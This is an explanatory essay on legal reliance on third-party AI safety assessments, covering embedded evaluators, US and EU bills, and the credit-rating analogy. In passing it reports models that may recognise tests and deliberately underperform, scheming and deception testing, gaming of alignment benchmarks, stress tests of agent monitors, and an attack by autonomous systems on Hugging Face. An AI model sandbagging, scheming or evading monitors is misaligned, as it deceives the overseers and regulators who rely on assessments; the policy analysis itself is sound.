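# Writing third-party AI safety assessments into law: regulatory reliance, shared errors and liability

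## What an AI safety assessment is and who carries it out

An AI safety assessment is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that built it (the developer), by an outside organisation (the assessor). It may be a test of what a model can do, a check on the developer's procedures, or a review that ends in a certificate. For most of their short history, these assessments had little legal standing. Developers invited assessors in, and the public read whatever was published. Governments have now begun to require assessments, license assessors, or reward developers for good results.

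Financial regulators did much the same with credit ratings, the grades that private agencies give to bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rules for banks, insurers and investment funds gave those grades legal force. The grades were badly wrong for a large class of mortgage securities, and critics blamed the rules as well as the agencies. Whether their criticism applies to AI depends a good deal on what an AI assessment is, and the term covers quite different activities.

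### Four kinds of assessment

A capability test measures what a model can do. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI arranged outside tests of its skill at long autonomous tasks, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (the most capable of their time), provided one of the measures. It gives a model tasks that skilled people have already been timed on, and estimates how long a task takes those people when the model succeeds at it half the time. For GPT-5 that length was a little over two hours, which newer models have long since exceeded.

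Success at such a task is strong evidence that the model has the skill. Failure is harder to interpret, because a better prompt or better tools might have brought the skill out, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. A skill score also doesn't establish how the model is inclined to use the skill, so assessors test that separately. In July 2026, Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol) for sabotage, strategic deception and scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that nobody gave the model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the results.

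In a safeguard test, an assessor tries to break the protections around a model, such as the filters that block dangerous requests or the software that monitors what AI agents do inside the company. OpenAI has confirmed that METR stress-tested its monitors, in an announcement quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The two organisations have provisionally agreed on another such assessment. An assessor who gets past a protection has proved that a particular hole exists, but a clean result shows only that the assessor did not find one in the time available.

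Both kinds of test can also miss risks if the assessor sees only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release, and that many depend as much on the procedures around the model as on the model itself. Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face, where the problem arose much earlier in development than outside testing usually began.

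A compliance audit examines a developer's procedures to check whether it has followed its own safety framework, a published set of commitments typically of the form "if our models reach this level of capability, we will take these precautions". Full audits of this kind are hard to find. The closest example is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers one section of one report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Both findings can be true, so a law would have to specify whether it judges developers on compliance with their frameworks or on actual danger. Anthropic might fail the first test while passing the second. Conversely, a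 developer with an undemanding framework could easily pass its audit while running serious risks.

Certification is a formal statement that a company or product meets a written standard. The usual example in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It lists what a company's system for managing AI should contain, such as clear responsibilities, risk assessments, records and internal reviews. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the certification firm Schellman had certified it under the standard. Such a certificate is evidence that procedures were in place when the certifier looked. It is little or no evidence of whether a given model is dangerous, and two certified companies could release models of very different risk. Certification is the easiest kind of assessment to write into a statute because the result is a yes or no.

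An assessment deserves less confidence the more the assessor had to take the developer's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this explicit. At the first level, which Brundage and colleagues called the peak of practice in January 2026, assessors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At the second, they also use more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth level is yet technically or organisationally feasible. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want every finding to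 state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions fail.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the risk that people lose control of an AI system. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training taught it to game the benchmark. If Cotra is right, an audit of a developer's loss-of-control risk in 2026 is closer to an informed opinion than to a measurement. Such opinions are still worth having, but their limits are a reason to be careful about which decisions depend on them.

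### Who does the work

A few organisations do most of the work that requires deep access to AI developers. METR, the most prominent, assessed the danger from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Apollo Research does similar work on scheming. Transluce, a nonprofit, studies how models behave and builds tools for overseeing them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also works with Anthropic.

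Britain and the United States have government bodies that test AI models. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. Both have examined models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticizes government testing. These institutes raise a different legal question from private assessors, because an official who acts on their findings is relying on another part of the state.

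Commercial firms are entering the field. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and their safeguards and carry out alignment assessments. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what assessors should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

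### The terms of access in late 2026

Accenture's work is an embedded assessment, a new type of arrangement in which the assessor's staff work inside the developer's offices and see some of what employees see. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded assessment in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same within days, although no statute required either commitment.

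Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. It likened the team to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, because a bank examiner is a public official with legal power to demand records, whereas METR's team is there by invitation. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that METR will publish its results and that Anthropic has no veto over them. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

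On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took eleven weeks, most of them before the October announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews, and that METR received no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

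Under the terms of that study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help rival developers. METR kept, and used, the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This protects against a misleading report, but outsiders, including any official who wanted to act on the study, must still trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

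OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reserves the right to redact confidential information and to ask for a delay in publication. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before publication.

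The details differ from one assessor to the next. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's internal tests of alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions with unusual frankness:

- OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
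- Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI covers the cost of computing.
- OpenAI sees the report in advance and may request redactions. Transluce may say publicly if these affected its conclusions.
- Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full text.

Apollo Research has a longer engagement, with six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can seek redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

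Several safety researchers consider this well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that the scopes are very narrow and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Transluce itself writes that its access is not "employee-like". The published terms support the critics more than OpenAI, though METR's access at Anthropic also left much out of public view.

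### Credit ratings, and the argument against relying on them

A credit rating is a published opinion, expressed as a grade, on how likely a borrower or a particular bond is to default, or fail to pay what it owes. On the best-known scale, grades run from AAA down to D. Three credit rating agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, issue most ratings. Investors originally paid for ratings by subscription, but since the 1970s the borrower that issues a bond has usually paid the agency that grades it. Regulators began using ratings because they wanted banks, insurers and funds to hold safe assets but had far too few staff to judge every bond. Ratings already existed and cost the government nothing. A regulator could restrict a fund to bonds above a certain grade, and anyone could quickly check whether the fund had complied.

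That is a case of regulatory reliance, in which a legal rule uses a private assessment in place of an official's own judgement, or as evidence for it. Critics of the credit-rating rules, notably the law professor Frank Partnoy, came to think that this convenience had serious drawbacks. Their case against regulatory reliance has four premises when applied to AI.

1. **Legal force creates demand unrelated to quality.** Once the law rewards a developer for holding an assessment, developers will want it for the reward, and an assessor can keep its customers even if its work is poor.
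2. **Reliance spreads shared errors.** If many officials, insurers and customers act on the same few assessments, a mistake in one of them turns up in all their decisions at the same time.
3. **Responsibility disappears.** The developer points to its assessment, the assessor calls its work an opinion, and the official points to the rule, so that nobody pays for the harm.
4. **Reliance is hard to undo.** Rules, contracts and habits grow up around the assessments, and removing them becomes costly even after everyone has seen that they fail.

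One of these premises can be false while the others hold. Excellent assessors could still share a blind spot, and a court could hold a careless assessor liable however many people had relied on its work. The premises also differ in how much they depend on legislation. The embedded arrangements of 2026 are voluntary and bring developers little legal reward, so the worry about demand is mostly about future statutes. Shared errors can arise without any statute, since METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

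## How much weight the law gives to an outside assessment

Laws vary in how much they rely on outside assessments. A law may only require a developer to disclose whether an assessment took place, or it may forbid the release of any model that has not passed one. Rules between these extremes differ greatly in how they affect lawsuits and how valuable a good result is to a developer.

Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for releasing the model carelessly. Before the release, an outside assessor had tested the model's safeguards and found no serious fault. The rule in force determines how much that finding helps the developer.

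| Degree of reliance | What the law provides | Effect on the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer must say whether an outsider assessed the model | The hospital learns that an assessment exists and can ask for it |
| Requirement | The developer must obtain an assessment | The developer avoids a penalty for skipping it, and gains nothing else |
| Evidence | A court may take the assessment into account | The finding counts for as much as the judge or jury thinks it deserves |
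| Presumption of care | A court must conclude that the developer was careful unless the hospital brings enough evidence against it | The hospital has to overcome the finding |
| Safe harbour | The assessment protects the developer from liability | The hospital loses, even if it can prove carelessness |
| Condition of release | The developer may not release the model without a favourable assessment | None directly, but a bad result would have kept the model off the market |

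The order is approximate because the rules apply at different stages. A condition of release controls market entry, while the other rules mostly affect what happens afterwards. A country could therefore require a certificate before release and still let the hospital win its case.

The presumption, the safe harbour and the condition of release are forms of hardwiring, meaning that a statute or regulation attaches a fixed legal consequence to an assessment's result. A judge or official who thinks the assessor did poor work is then less able to act on that opinion, and sometimes cannot act on it at all.

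The comparison with credit ratings depends mostly on whether a law requires an assessment or rewards a good one. A requirement gives the developer a reason to hire an assessor, while a reward gives it a reason to look for an assessor who will supply the answer it wants. The credit-rating rules worked as rewards, because a bond benefited under them only if its rating was high enough. The worry that legal force creates demand unrelated to quality therefore applies mainly to rewards. Bare requirements have a milder version of the problem, since a developer that has to hire somebody may choose whoever charges least or looks least closely.

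A good result can benefit a developer even if no statute promises anything for it, because an official may punish the developer for a bad one.

### Promises with no legal force

The most prominent American commitment to outside assessment in late 2026 is voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies promised internal controls on their models, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it, according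 to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The accord had no dates until December, when the companies accepted those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire its external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee. None of these dates requires the auditors to finish anything. Oddly, the deadline for hiring the auditors is also a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably audit against.

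An accord like this gives an assessment no weight in law, and it may change little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have assessors inside the company. It matters more as a possible first draft of a law. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Legislators who did so would have to decide how much weight an auditor's report should have, which a voluntary promise can leave open.

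### Laws that only require an assessment

Some laws already require audits of algorithms, including New York City's rule on bias in hiring software and the European Union's rule for large online platforms. For frontier AI, the clearest American example is Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in May 2026. It requires large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, and to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance.

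The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, describes what the Illinois auditor must report, mainly whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The auditor must also explain any material deviation, assess the company's internal controls, describe the method and the information reviewed, and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report. The state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency can read the full report, and the public gets a high-level summary.

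These duties give the developer no benefit for a clean audit. If the hospital sued in Illinois, the developer could not claim protection under SB 315. A bad audit does create a risk for the developer, because the report gives evidence of a violation to the officials who enforce the statute.

The committee wrote its analysis in early July, when Governor Pritzker had signalled that he would sign SB 315. Later that month, the sponsors of a federal bill counted it among the state laws their bill would override.

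As of July 2026, California had repeatedly tried and failed to pass a requirement of this kind. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have made large developers hire an auditor every year. The version that passed instead requires them to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care also lost their audit requirements. Two newer chatbot bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, were still pending in July. They would require chatbot operators to undergo an annual audit and the Attorney General to set professional standards for auditors.

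In a letter the committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations opposed such a bill, calling the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have certified credentials, follow clear standards, and face legal consequences for misconduct or negligence. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of any framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. An industry that doesn't want audits could use this objection to delay them, but it deserves some weight because it fits what assessors themselves say about the immaturity of their methods. If a law requires audits without defining what makes one competent, some will probably be poor.

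### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Its lead sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July and its referral the same day to two House committees, where it remained in early September. Its prospects look poor because, at the end of September, Trump still opposed federal legislation and Duball described Congress as at an impasse.

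The bill combines several degrees of reliance and applies them by size of developer.

Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report when it releases the model. Among other things, the report must state how far a third party took part in assessing the model, but this is only a disclosure requirement.

Large developers must also hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with their own safety framework. A developer is large if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor must have demonstrated competence but does not need a licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

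"Very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over the same period, must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government. Unlike a compliance auditor, the IVO examines whether the developer's framework and precautions are adequate, including for models that the company uses only internally. The bill also directs a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

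Adequate here means that the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by the model with no meaningful human oversight, causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage.

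The wording can be read as a comparison of expected values. On a literal reading, a model with $50 billion of expected benefits and a one per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe would pass, because its expected harm is only $10 billion (0.01 × $1 trillion). Many people would want a say before anyone took that gamble. No capability or safeguard test can settle whether it is acceptable, so the bill gives private assessors a political judgement to make as well as a technical one. Cotra argues that the technical judgement is already hard for loss-of-control risk.

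The procedure is more careful than the standard:

1. The IVO reports at least every six months, and sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment.
2. Within fourteen days the developer tells the IVO what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. The developer passes the opinion to the Under Secretary, no later than thirty days after it first received the report.

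If new information overturns an earlier finding that the developer's precautions were adequate, the IVO must say so within seven days. This partly meets Brundage and colleagues' demand that findings lapse when the conditions they depend on no longer hold.

A developer that refuses to hire an IVO, or denies it access, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. Getting a bad assessment is not a listed violation. A developer could apparently reply that it will not follow the IVO's advice, and the government would then receive the IVO's opinion of that reply. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might limit a developer's freedom to refuse the advice, but the phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs and may apply only to them.

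#### From a finding to an emergency order

The bill gives an assessment its greatest weight in an emergency. If an IVO determines that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

The referral doesn't stop anything by itself. The Secretary has to make a separate written finding that includes the supporting facts, and can also act without a referral from an IVO. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination, expires after 45 days. A final order expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify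 the order. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million per violation per day.

Formally, then, an official makes the decision, using the private assessment. Practice could differ, because a Secretary with few technical staff would find it hard to do nothing when a licensed assessor warns of imminent catastrophe. The opposite case also deserves legislators' attention. If no referral comes, the Secretary may take that as proof that nothing is wrong, although the bill gives it no such meaning. Developers would also have good reason to prefer an IVO that is slow to recognise an emergency, even though the bill offers no reward for a clean report. The bill would also shield licensed IVOs from most lawsuits, and it makes their licences depend partly on how the models they assessed turn out.

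The bill would also override much state law. States could not impose new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets. A federal audit requirement would therefore replace the one in Illinois. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations.

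### California's SB 813, version by version

California's SB 813, written by State Senator Jerry McNerney, gave less weight to outside assessments as it went through the legislature. The bill initially offered something close to a safe harbour, but this was later reduced to a rule of evidence.

The earliest version gave developers an affirmative defence, which is a fact that a defendant can prove to defeat a claim even if everything the claimant alleges is true. A developer could have used this defence if its system held a certificate from an approved assessor. In the hospital's case, proving that the system was certified would normally have defeated the claim, even if the hospital could show that the developer had been careless. Such a certificate is worth a great deal of money to a company facing large claims, and it is worth the same whether the assessor did the work well or badly.

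In 2025 a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care replaced the defence. This weakened developers' protection, since a claimant with strong evidence could now overcome the certificate and win. It is less clear how much a presumption adds to ordinary law, because anyone suing for negligence, including the hospital, already has to prove carelessness. The presumption would have helped developers mainly by raising the amount of evidence a claimant needed to get a hearing, and perhaps by influencing how a jury saw the case.

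By June 2026 the bill had changed again, into a plan for setting standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a seven-member state commission would have written minimum compliance standards, for whether a system met the requirements of state law, and advanced safety standards, for whether it substantially exceeded them. IVOs, which the committee called "super-auditors", would have specialised in applying the advanced standards.

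Supporters liked the division of labour. The Alliance for Secure AI argued that a standing body could keep technical requirements up to date, whereas requirements in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could have the expertise to oversee standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also complained that nobody could tell whether the standards would be advice or "de facto regulatory benchmarks". The second objection was stronger, because a voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice, without a vote in the legislature, if courts, insurers and customers all come to expect it.

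The committee's amendments of 1 July addressed the part of that uncertainty that concerned an audit's effect in court. They provided that the fact of an audit under the state's standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after the Senate approved a further amended version by 37 votes to none on 30 August, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text. Some commentary from July 2026 prematurely describes the bill as failed. The enacted version drops the commission and the two tiers of standards but keeps the sentence about evidence almost word for word.

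#### What the enacted law does

The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an assessor can gain or lose IVO status. The agency has to consider the assessor's methods, technical staff and independence. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. No developer has to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January, a year before the agency's deadline.

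The sentence on evidence applies when someone sues over harm from an AI system. It is narrower than the earlier versions in some ways and looser in others.

- It makes relevant "the fact that an audit has been performed", without mentioning a good result. The hospital could presumably use an unfavourable audit against the developer.
- It does not say that an IVO must have done the work. What counts is that the auditor followed a standard "identified under this chapter".
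- It leaves unclear which standards those are. The agency's main task under the final text is to set criteria for assessors, and although it has to consider existing standards along the way, the law never tells it to adopt a list of standards for AI systems. Courts may have to work this out.

A separate clause provides that failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself.

In the hospital's case, an audit is one piece of evidence among others. A jury could find that the auditor looked in the wrong places, or that the developer ignored a danger outside the audit's scope. American courts have long treated compliance with an industry's customs similarly, as evidence that helps the defendant but doesn't settle the case. A developer's lawyers might well have got a careful audit admitted as evidence without SB 813, so the legal reward for having one is small.

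An outside assessment may carry more weight in practice than the law gives it. Jurors who hear that the State of California designated the assessor may take its report as the state's approval of the AI system. To guard against this, the law requires the agency to state on its website that the state endorses no AI system, but a juror is unlikely to have read that statement.

A companion bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, would set up a state registry of AI auditors. In June the two bills were tied together, so that SB 813 would take effect only if AB 1405 also became law. The enacted SB 813 has no such condition. On 1 July AB 1405 was waiting in the Senate Appropriations Committee. A registry falls outside the scale because it records who the auditors are and gives their findings no weight. It would still help a court or regulator check who an auditor is.

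Other states have taken up the same idea. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed SB 813, arguing in part that developers would face conflicting best practices across the country. In a letter quoted by the committee, TechNet cites an IVO proposal in Ohio, HB 628, and a pilot programme in Connecticut, which it attributes to SB 5 but other accounts attribute to HB 5222. The FRONTIER Act would probably not preempt SB 813, because it blocks state obligations on developers and SB 813 creates none.

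### Making release depend on an assessment

The strongest degree of reliance already exists in European law, though for fewer AI systems than people often suppose. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a company may not sell a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, until it has completed a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the legal requirements. For most kinds of high-risk system, the company does this assessment itself. For others, it needs a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has authorised to check products before sale. This applies mainly to biometric systems whose makers have not fully applied the official technical standards, and to AI inside products, such as medical devices, whose own safety rules already require a notified body.

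The Act also contains a "presumption of conformity", which depends mainly on following standards rather than on certification by a notified body. If a system follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request and the EU's Official Journal has listed, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can earn this presumption without any outsider having looked at its product. The exception is cybersecurity, where a certificate under an EU scheme brings its own presumption.

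None of this makes a frontier model's release depend on a private assessor, because the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Under those rules, which have applied since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission supervises the developers, and notified bodies have no role. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, with another year for AI inside regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

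In the United States, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed going further for frontier models. In 2024, Anthropic expected the law to require some kind of third-party testing, but thought it too early to say what kind would be appropriate. In a June 2026 essay that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and called for rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The authorities would block or reverse the release of any model that did not meet high safety standards.

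This would be hardwiring if a failed test automatically stopped a release. The law would then have handed the decision to the tester, and every developer would want a lenient tester. If an official first weighed the test along with other evidence, the tester would be an adviser. The aircraft comparison suggests that an official would decide, since the Federal Aviation Administration is a public agency.

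The legislative framework that Anthropic published with the essay is milder. Evaluators would review the developer's own risk report, with access to an unredacted copy and to the most capable models. They would publish their view of the report's rigour and conclusions, including any disagreement about the level of risk. The law would require the review and its publication, but the review need not end in a pass or a fail. The framework also suggests government or pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer for their income.

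In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined legislation that would combine outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories with a government power to block risky training. Because the government would hold that power, an official could overrule an assessor who judged the training safe or one who judged it too risky. The government would need enough expertise of its own to know when to do so.

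## Why legal force can make a weak assessment valuable

The first version of California's SB 813 would have given developers reason to buy a certificate both for the information in it and for the defence against lawsuits that came with it. An assessor has to do good work to provide useful information, but it can provide the legal defence as long as it stays approved.

Frank Partnoy made this argument about credit ratings almost a decade before the 2008 crisis. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), he asked how a AAA rating differs from a film critic's thumbs-up, and answered that legal rules had come to depend on the rating. He used the term "regulatory licence" for the value a rating has because the law rewards holding it, apart from any information the rating carries.

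### Partnoy's argument

Most legal scholars in the 1990s held that rating agencies depended on their reputations. An agency rates thousands of bonds, so a dishonest grade would earn it one fee and endanger all the others. On this view, agencies that kept missing defaults should have lost business. Partnoy thought they had missed many, including Orange County's in California, and that they often downgraded bonds only after investors knew the bad news. Yet the agencies were very profitable and more important than ever.

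Partnoy's explanation runs in five steps.

1. Where no rule mentions ratings, an agency sells information and has to be accurate to stay in business.
2. A rule that makes life cheaper for the issuers or owners of highly rated bonds gives the agency something else to sell, the regulatory licence.
3. The licence saves its holder the same amount whether the rating is right or wrong.
4. If the rule counts only the ratings of a few approved agencies, a more accurate newcomer cannot take their customers.
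5. An approved agency can therefore let its accuracy slip and keep its business, provided that the regulator does not withdraw its approval.

Partnoy illustrates this with an imaginary company, Upton Sinclair, Inc., that certifies meat. As long as the company depends only on shoppers' trust, it must reject bad meat. Then the Department of Agriculture decides that people may buy only meat with a Grade A seal, and that only a few approved companies, including Upton, may award the seal. Upton can now certify meat bulked out with fat and filler, because shoppers need its seal even if they think less of the company.

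The proviso in the last step matters because a regulator that checked the meat and struck off careless certifiers would restore the incentive to be careful. The FRONTIER Act is meant to do something similar by making an assessor's licence depend partly on how the models it assessed turn out. Partnoy's argument is strongest where the regulator adopted private assessments because it could not do the checking itself. Such a regulator has trouble telling a good assessor from a bad one.

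At the fourth step, limiting the number of agencies protects the low-quality ones, but opening the field is also risky. Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2014) point out in *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* that, at the extreme, a firm wanting better grades for its investments could set up an agency to award them.

One of Partnoy's examples fits the theory less well. A group of insurance companies founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1901 to test electrical appliances and other products for hazards, and its mark became widely trusted without legal backing. Later the federal workplace safety agency named it as an authorised tester, and the mark began to give manufacturers some protection from liability. Partnoy takes this as a sign that the regulatory licence explains part of the mark's value. But the article gives no evidence that the testing got worse, so some assessors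 may stay careful even when legal force would let them be careless.

### How ratings entered the rules

Regulators adopted ratings gradually, usually in response to an emergency. In 1930 the Federal Reserve Banks began using ratings to examine their member banks' bond holdings. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, issued the first formal rule in September 1931, during the Depression. Banks could value bonds rated BBB or higher at the price they had paid, but had to write down lower-rated ones. BBB is still the lowest grade that counts as "investment grade".

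In February 1936 the Comptroller went further and banned banks from buying "distinctly and predominantly speculative" securities. The ruling referred banks to "recognized rating manuals" for the meaning of those words, and required support from at least two manuals in doubtful cases. According to Partnoy, more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bond issues failed the test. The Missouri Bankers Association protested that nobody had ever delegated such a judgement to private agencies, and that the agencies' record did not justify it. The Comptroller replied in May that the office did not intend to delegate anything and that bank directors remained responsible for their investments, but banks largely stopped buying bonds rated below BBB.

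These early rules did not limit who could publish a manual. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed that in June 1975 with its net capital rule for broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for themselves and their customers. Broker-dealers must hold a minimum amount of capital, and when they calculate their capital, they must deduct a percentage, called a "haircut", from the market value of each security they own. The new rule allowed smaller haircuts on highly rated bonds, but counted only ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO. In a March 1976 letter, the SEC made clear that this meant Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

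*Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history based on the SEC's archives, shows that the commission's own staff had warned it. Some officials doubted that the ratings were reliable, worried that bond issuers paid for them, and wanted to use market prices instead. The SEC published no criteria for becoming an NRSRO until Congress required it to in 2006. Behr and colleagues count only four newcomers in the 25 years after 1975, all of which merged or became part of the original three.

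Historians disagree about how much the 1975 rule mattered. Richard Sylla, cited in the same history, treats the NRSRO label as a minor detail in the growth of an industry that investors needed anyway. Marc Flandreau and Joanna Kinga Sławatyniec trace regulators' reliance on ratings to early twentieth-century court cases, in which judges accepted the use of ratings as a sign of sound business judgement. If they are right, courts can start this kind of reliance without legislation. California's new rule that an audit is relevant evidence could have a similar effect, depending on how judges apply it.

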